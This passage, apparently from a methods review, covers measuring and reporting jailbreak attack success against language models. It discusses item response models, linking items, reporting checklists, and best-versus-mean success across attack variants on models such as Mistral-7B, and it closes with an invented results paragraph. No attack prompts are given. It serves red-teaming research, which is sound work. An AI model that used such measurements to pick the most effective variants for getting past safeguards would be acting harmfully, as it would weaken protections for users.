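| R | 50 refusals, 50 rated 5 for both qualities | 0.50 | 50% |

Only attack R produced complete answers. The score is also zero for both a refusal and a reply that goes along with the request but is neither specific nor convincing. It doesn't reflect how dangerous the request is, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend considering severity separately. Reporting the share of responses at each grade avoids most of these problems.

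*CalibratedRubric* (2026), a paper on scoring open-ended answers, notes that an item with *L* grades can carry up to *L* − 1 times as much information as a yes-or-no item. A three-grade scale could therefore provide as much information as up to twice as many yes-or-no responses, but only if the grades mark real differences. The paper had no graded data to test this. It also warns that AI judges share training data and conventions, so two judges may agree because they make the same mistakes.

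### Item response models

Item response models put models and requests on a single scale. The Rasch model is the simplest. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes an extension, the many-facet Rasch model, that adds terms for other influences, such as how severe a rater is. An attack could be one of these terms:

log-odds of success = model's tendency to comply + attack's strength − request's difficulty

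Under this model, the information one response gives about an attack's strength is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so it takes about 25 responses at 99% to give as much information as one at 50%. If every model refuses a request, or every model accepts it, the results show only that the request's difficulty lies outside the range of the test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to results from 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks, after dropping the items on which all the AI models performed the same.

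**Linking items** are needed to compare attacks from different tests. Suppose two teams attack the same model. Attack X succeeds on 70% of the first team's requests and attack Y on 50% of the second team's, but the first team's requests may be easier. If both teams also run 100 shared requests, and X succeeds on 30% of them and Y on 50%, then Y is stronger by 0.85 in log-odds. The first team's own requests turn out to be easier than the shared ones by 1.69. (This simple version treats requests within a set as equally difficult.)

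The link fails if an attack or model changes which shared requests are hard. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that using common item values assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way for every group being compared. An attack that works only on certain kinds of request would violate this assumption.

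Wang and colleagues built such a scale for refusing harmful requests, with 293 linking items whose difficulties they fixed using the nine reference models. Leaving out any one of those models changed its own estimated position by at most 0.034 in log-odds. The scale was less reliable for a new model far outside the reference range of −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B's estimated position was 4.91 on a short adaptive test, 3.60 on all the linking items, and 3.28 after they added 47 requests close to its level.

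### Savings and weaknesses of item response models

Most applications of item response theory to AI safety aim to test models with fewer items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) that picks each item based on the model's previous answers. On one benchmark of 5,694 items, six well-chosen items ranked models almost as the full set did (correlation 0.91). On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, randomly chosen items did just as well as those picked by the method.

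These methods need many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half, meaning the items that separated those models most sharply. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding priors raised this to 76%. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites Jiang and colleagues' warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item values well. Takayama and Shimizu add that querying the same model repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't create new test takers. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models and Pal tested twelve, so neither study could have calibrated its requests this way.

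Researchers also disagree about which statistical model to use. Wang and colleagues chose the Rasch model because it makes item difficulties comparable across different groups of AI models, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it because discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. If discrimination varies as much for attacks, an attack that moves a model by one unit might raise the log-odds by 0.3 on some requests and 3 on others, and no single odds ratio would describe its effect. Whether it does is still an open question, because both studies compared models rather than attacks.

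There may be no single scale for safety in general. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) criticises two well-known applications for not reporting how well their statistical models fit the data. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that item values are specific to the AI models tested.

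These statistical models don't remove the ceiling either. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 AI models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet Spagliardi and colleagues' estimates of their safety levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. In their example, one model scored 0.957 (43 unsafe responses) and another scored 0.999 (one unsafe response). The second is very probably safer, but the estimate of how much safer depends heavily on that one response.

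A pilot is usually better for a single study of a few models, while item response models are more worthwhile for a benchmark that many teams will reuse.

### What to report

The next table gives a minimum standard for reporting uplift and compares it with the checklist at the end of Pal's study.

| Item | Reason | In Pal's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and valid responses in each condition | Readers can calculate any measure and see how few successes it depends on | Yes |
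| Both success rates, with intervals | A measure of uplift doesn't show the starting rate | Yes |
| Percentage-point difference | Gives the number of additional harmful answers | No |
| One relative measure, chosen in advance | A researcher who chooses afterwards can pick the ranking they prefer | Partly (log-odds shift, for models of different strength) |
| Treatment of zeros | A correction can change an odds ratio severalfold | No |
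| Outcome of every response, labelled by request and condition | Allows paired analysis and other attempt budgets | No |
| Check on a second scale | Shows whether the ranking depends on the measure | Partly (absolute rates alongside log-odds) |

Pal's data show why counts matter. The overall rates are averages of category rates rounded to whole percentages, so the roughly seven successes behind the lowest control rate could be anywhere from six to nine, a range over which the log-odds vary by 0.4. Pal also had to treat the two conditions as independent when calculating standard errors, because accounting for the pairing requires prompt-level data.

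Researchers can publish prompt-level data without publishing harmful answers by releasing only the judge's labels. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a shared repository for evaluation results, and demonstrates their use by fitting an item response model to several datasets.

Pal's checklist includes several items that the table leaves out: the judge's error rates on each model, the share of incoherent replies, identical text-generation settings, at least three runs for hosted models, and the model names and dates. These belong in any report because they affect whether the rates are comparable. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, 31% of the replies under attack were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. Under the harshest assumption, that all of these were wrongly counted as successes, the attack success rate would fall from 70.8% to 39.7%.

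The checklist's last two items, avoiding model size as a proxy for safety and recording the evaluator's location, are less generally useful. Pal found no detectable effect of location. Nguyen and colleagues add the definition of success, the limit on responses and the rule for stopping, which are more important.

### Best and mean success across variants

Many attacks have adjustable settings, and papers often report only the most successful combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (May 2026) proposed that researchers report the success rate of every variant they tested, the best and mean rates, and two new measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the best rate minus the mean rate, divided by the best rate. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded.

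They tested two attacks on 100 requests. Some of their results were:

| Model and attack | Variants | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, first attack | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.42 | 88% |
| Mistral-7B, second attack | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second attack | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the second attack has the higher best success rate, but the first has the higher mean. Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate matters, since a real attacker can use the best variant, but want the other figures reported too. Most of the extra work is in analysis, because researchers usually run several variants anyway to choose one.

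However, the mean depends on which variants the researcher includes. The second attack has two settings, and its high sensitivity on Mistral-7B comes mostly from values of one setting at which the attack rarely works. Among the six variants that share the best value of that setting, the mean is 65.7% and the sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.19. A researcher could therefore make an attack look more or less consistent by changing the range of settings tested.

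Union Coverage is a success rate over many attempts, so it needs a comparison that uses the same number of attempts. The three strongest variants of the first attack in the table succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their successes had been independent, the three together would have covered 93% of requests, but they covered only 88%. The rise from 69% to 88% therefore doesn't show that the variants specialise in different requests, and running the best one three times might have covered about as many. The proposal also doesn't require a control rate, which is needed to calculate uplift. It is a useful addition to the table of seven items but can't replace it.

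### An example of a results paragraph

The paragraph below reports an invented test of one attack on two models, with one response per request in each condition.

> A pilot selected 300 requests that at least one of the models sometimes answered, and the main test collected new responses to them with and without the attack. Model A complied with 36 plain requests (12.0%, 95% interval 8.8% to 16.2%) and with 186 under attack (62.0%, 56.4% to 67.3%), a gain of 50.0 percentage points (44.0 to 56.0). Model B complied with 9 plain requests (3.0%, 1.6% to 5.6%) and with 105 under attack (35.0%, 29.8% to 40.6%), a gain of 32.0 points (26.5 to 37.5). The within-prompt odds ratio, the relative measure chosen in advance, was 31 for model A (13 to 97) and 33 for model B (11 to 163). For model A, 155 requests succeeded only under attack and 5 only without it; for model B, the counts were 99 and 3. None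 of these counts was zero, so the planned correction of adding one half was not needed. The relative risk, reported as a second scale, was 5.2 for model A and 11.7 for model B, which reverses the order of the percentage-point gains. The attack therefore produced more additional harmful answers from model A, but the test does not show that it was stronger against that model. A person reread all 45 responses judged compliant without the attack and agreed with the judge on each. The published data include the judge's label for every response.
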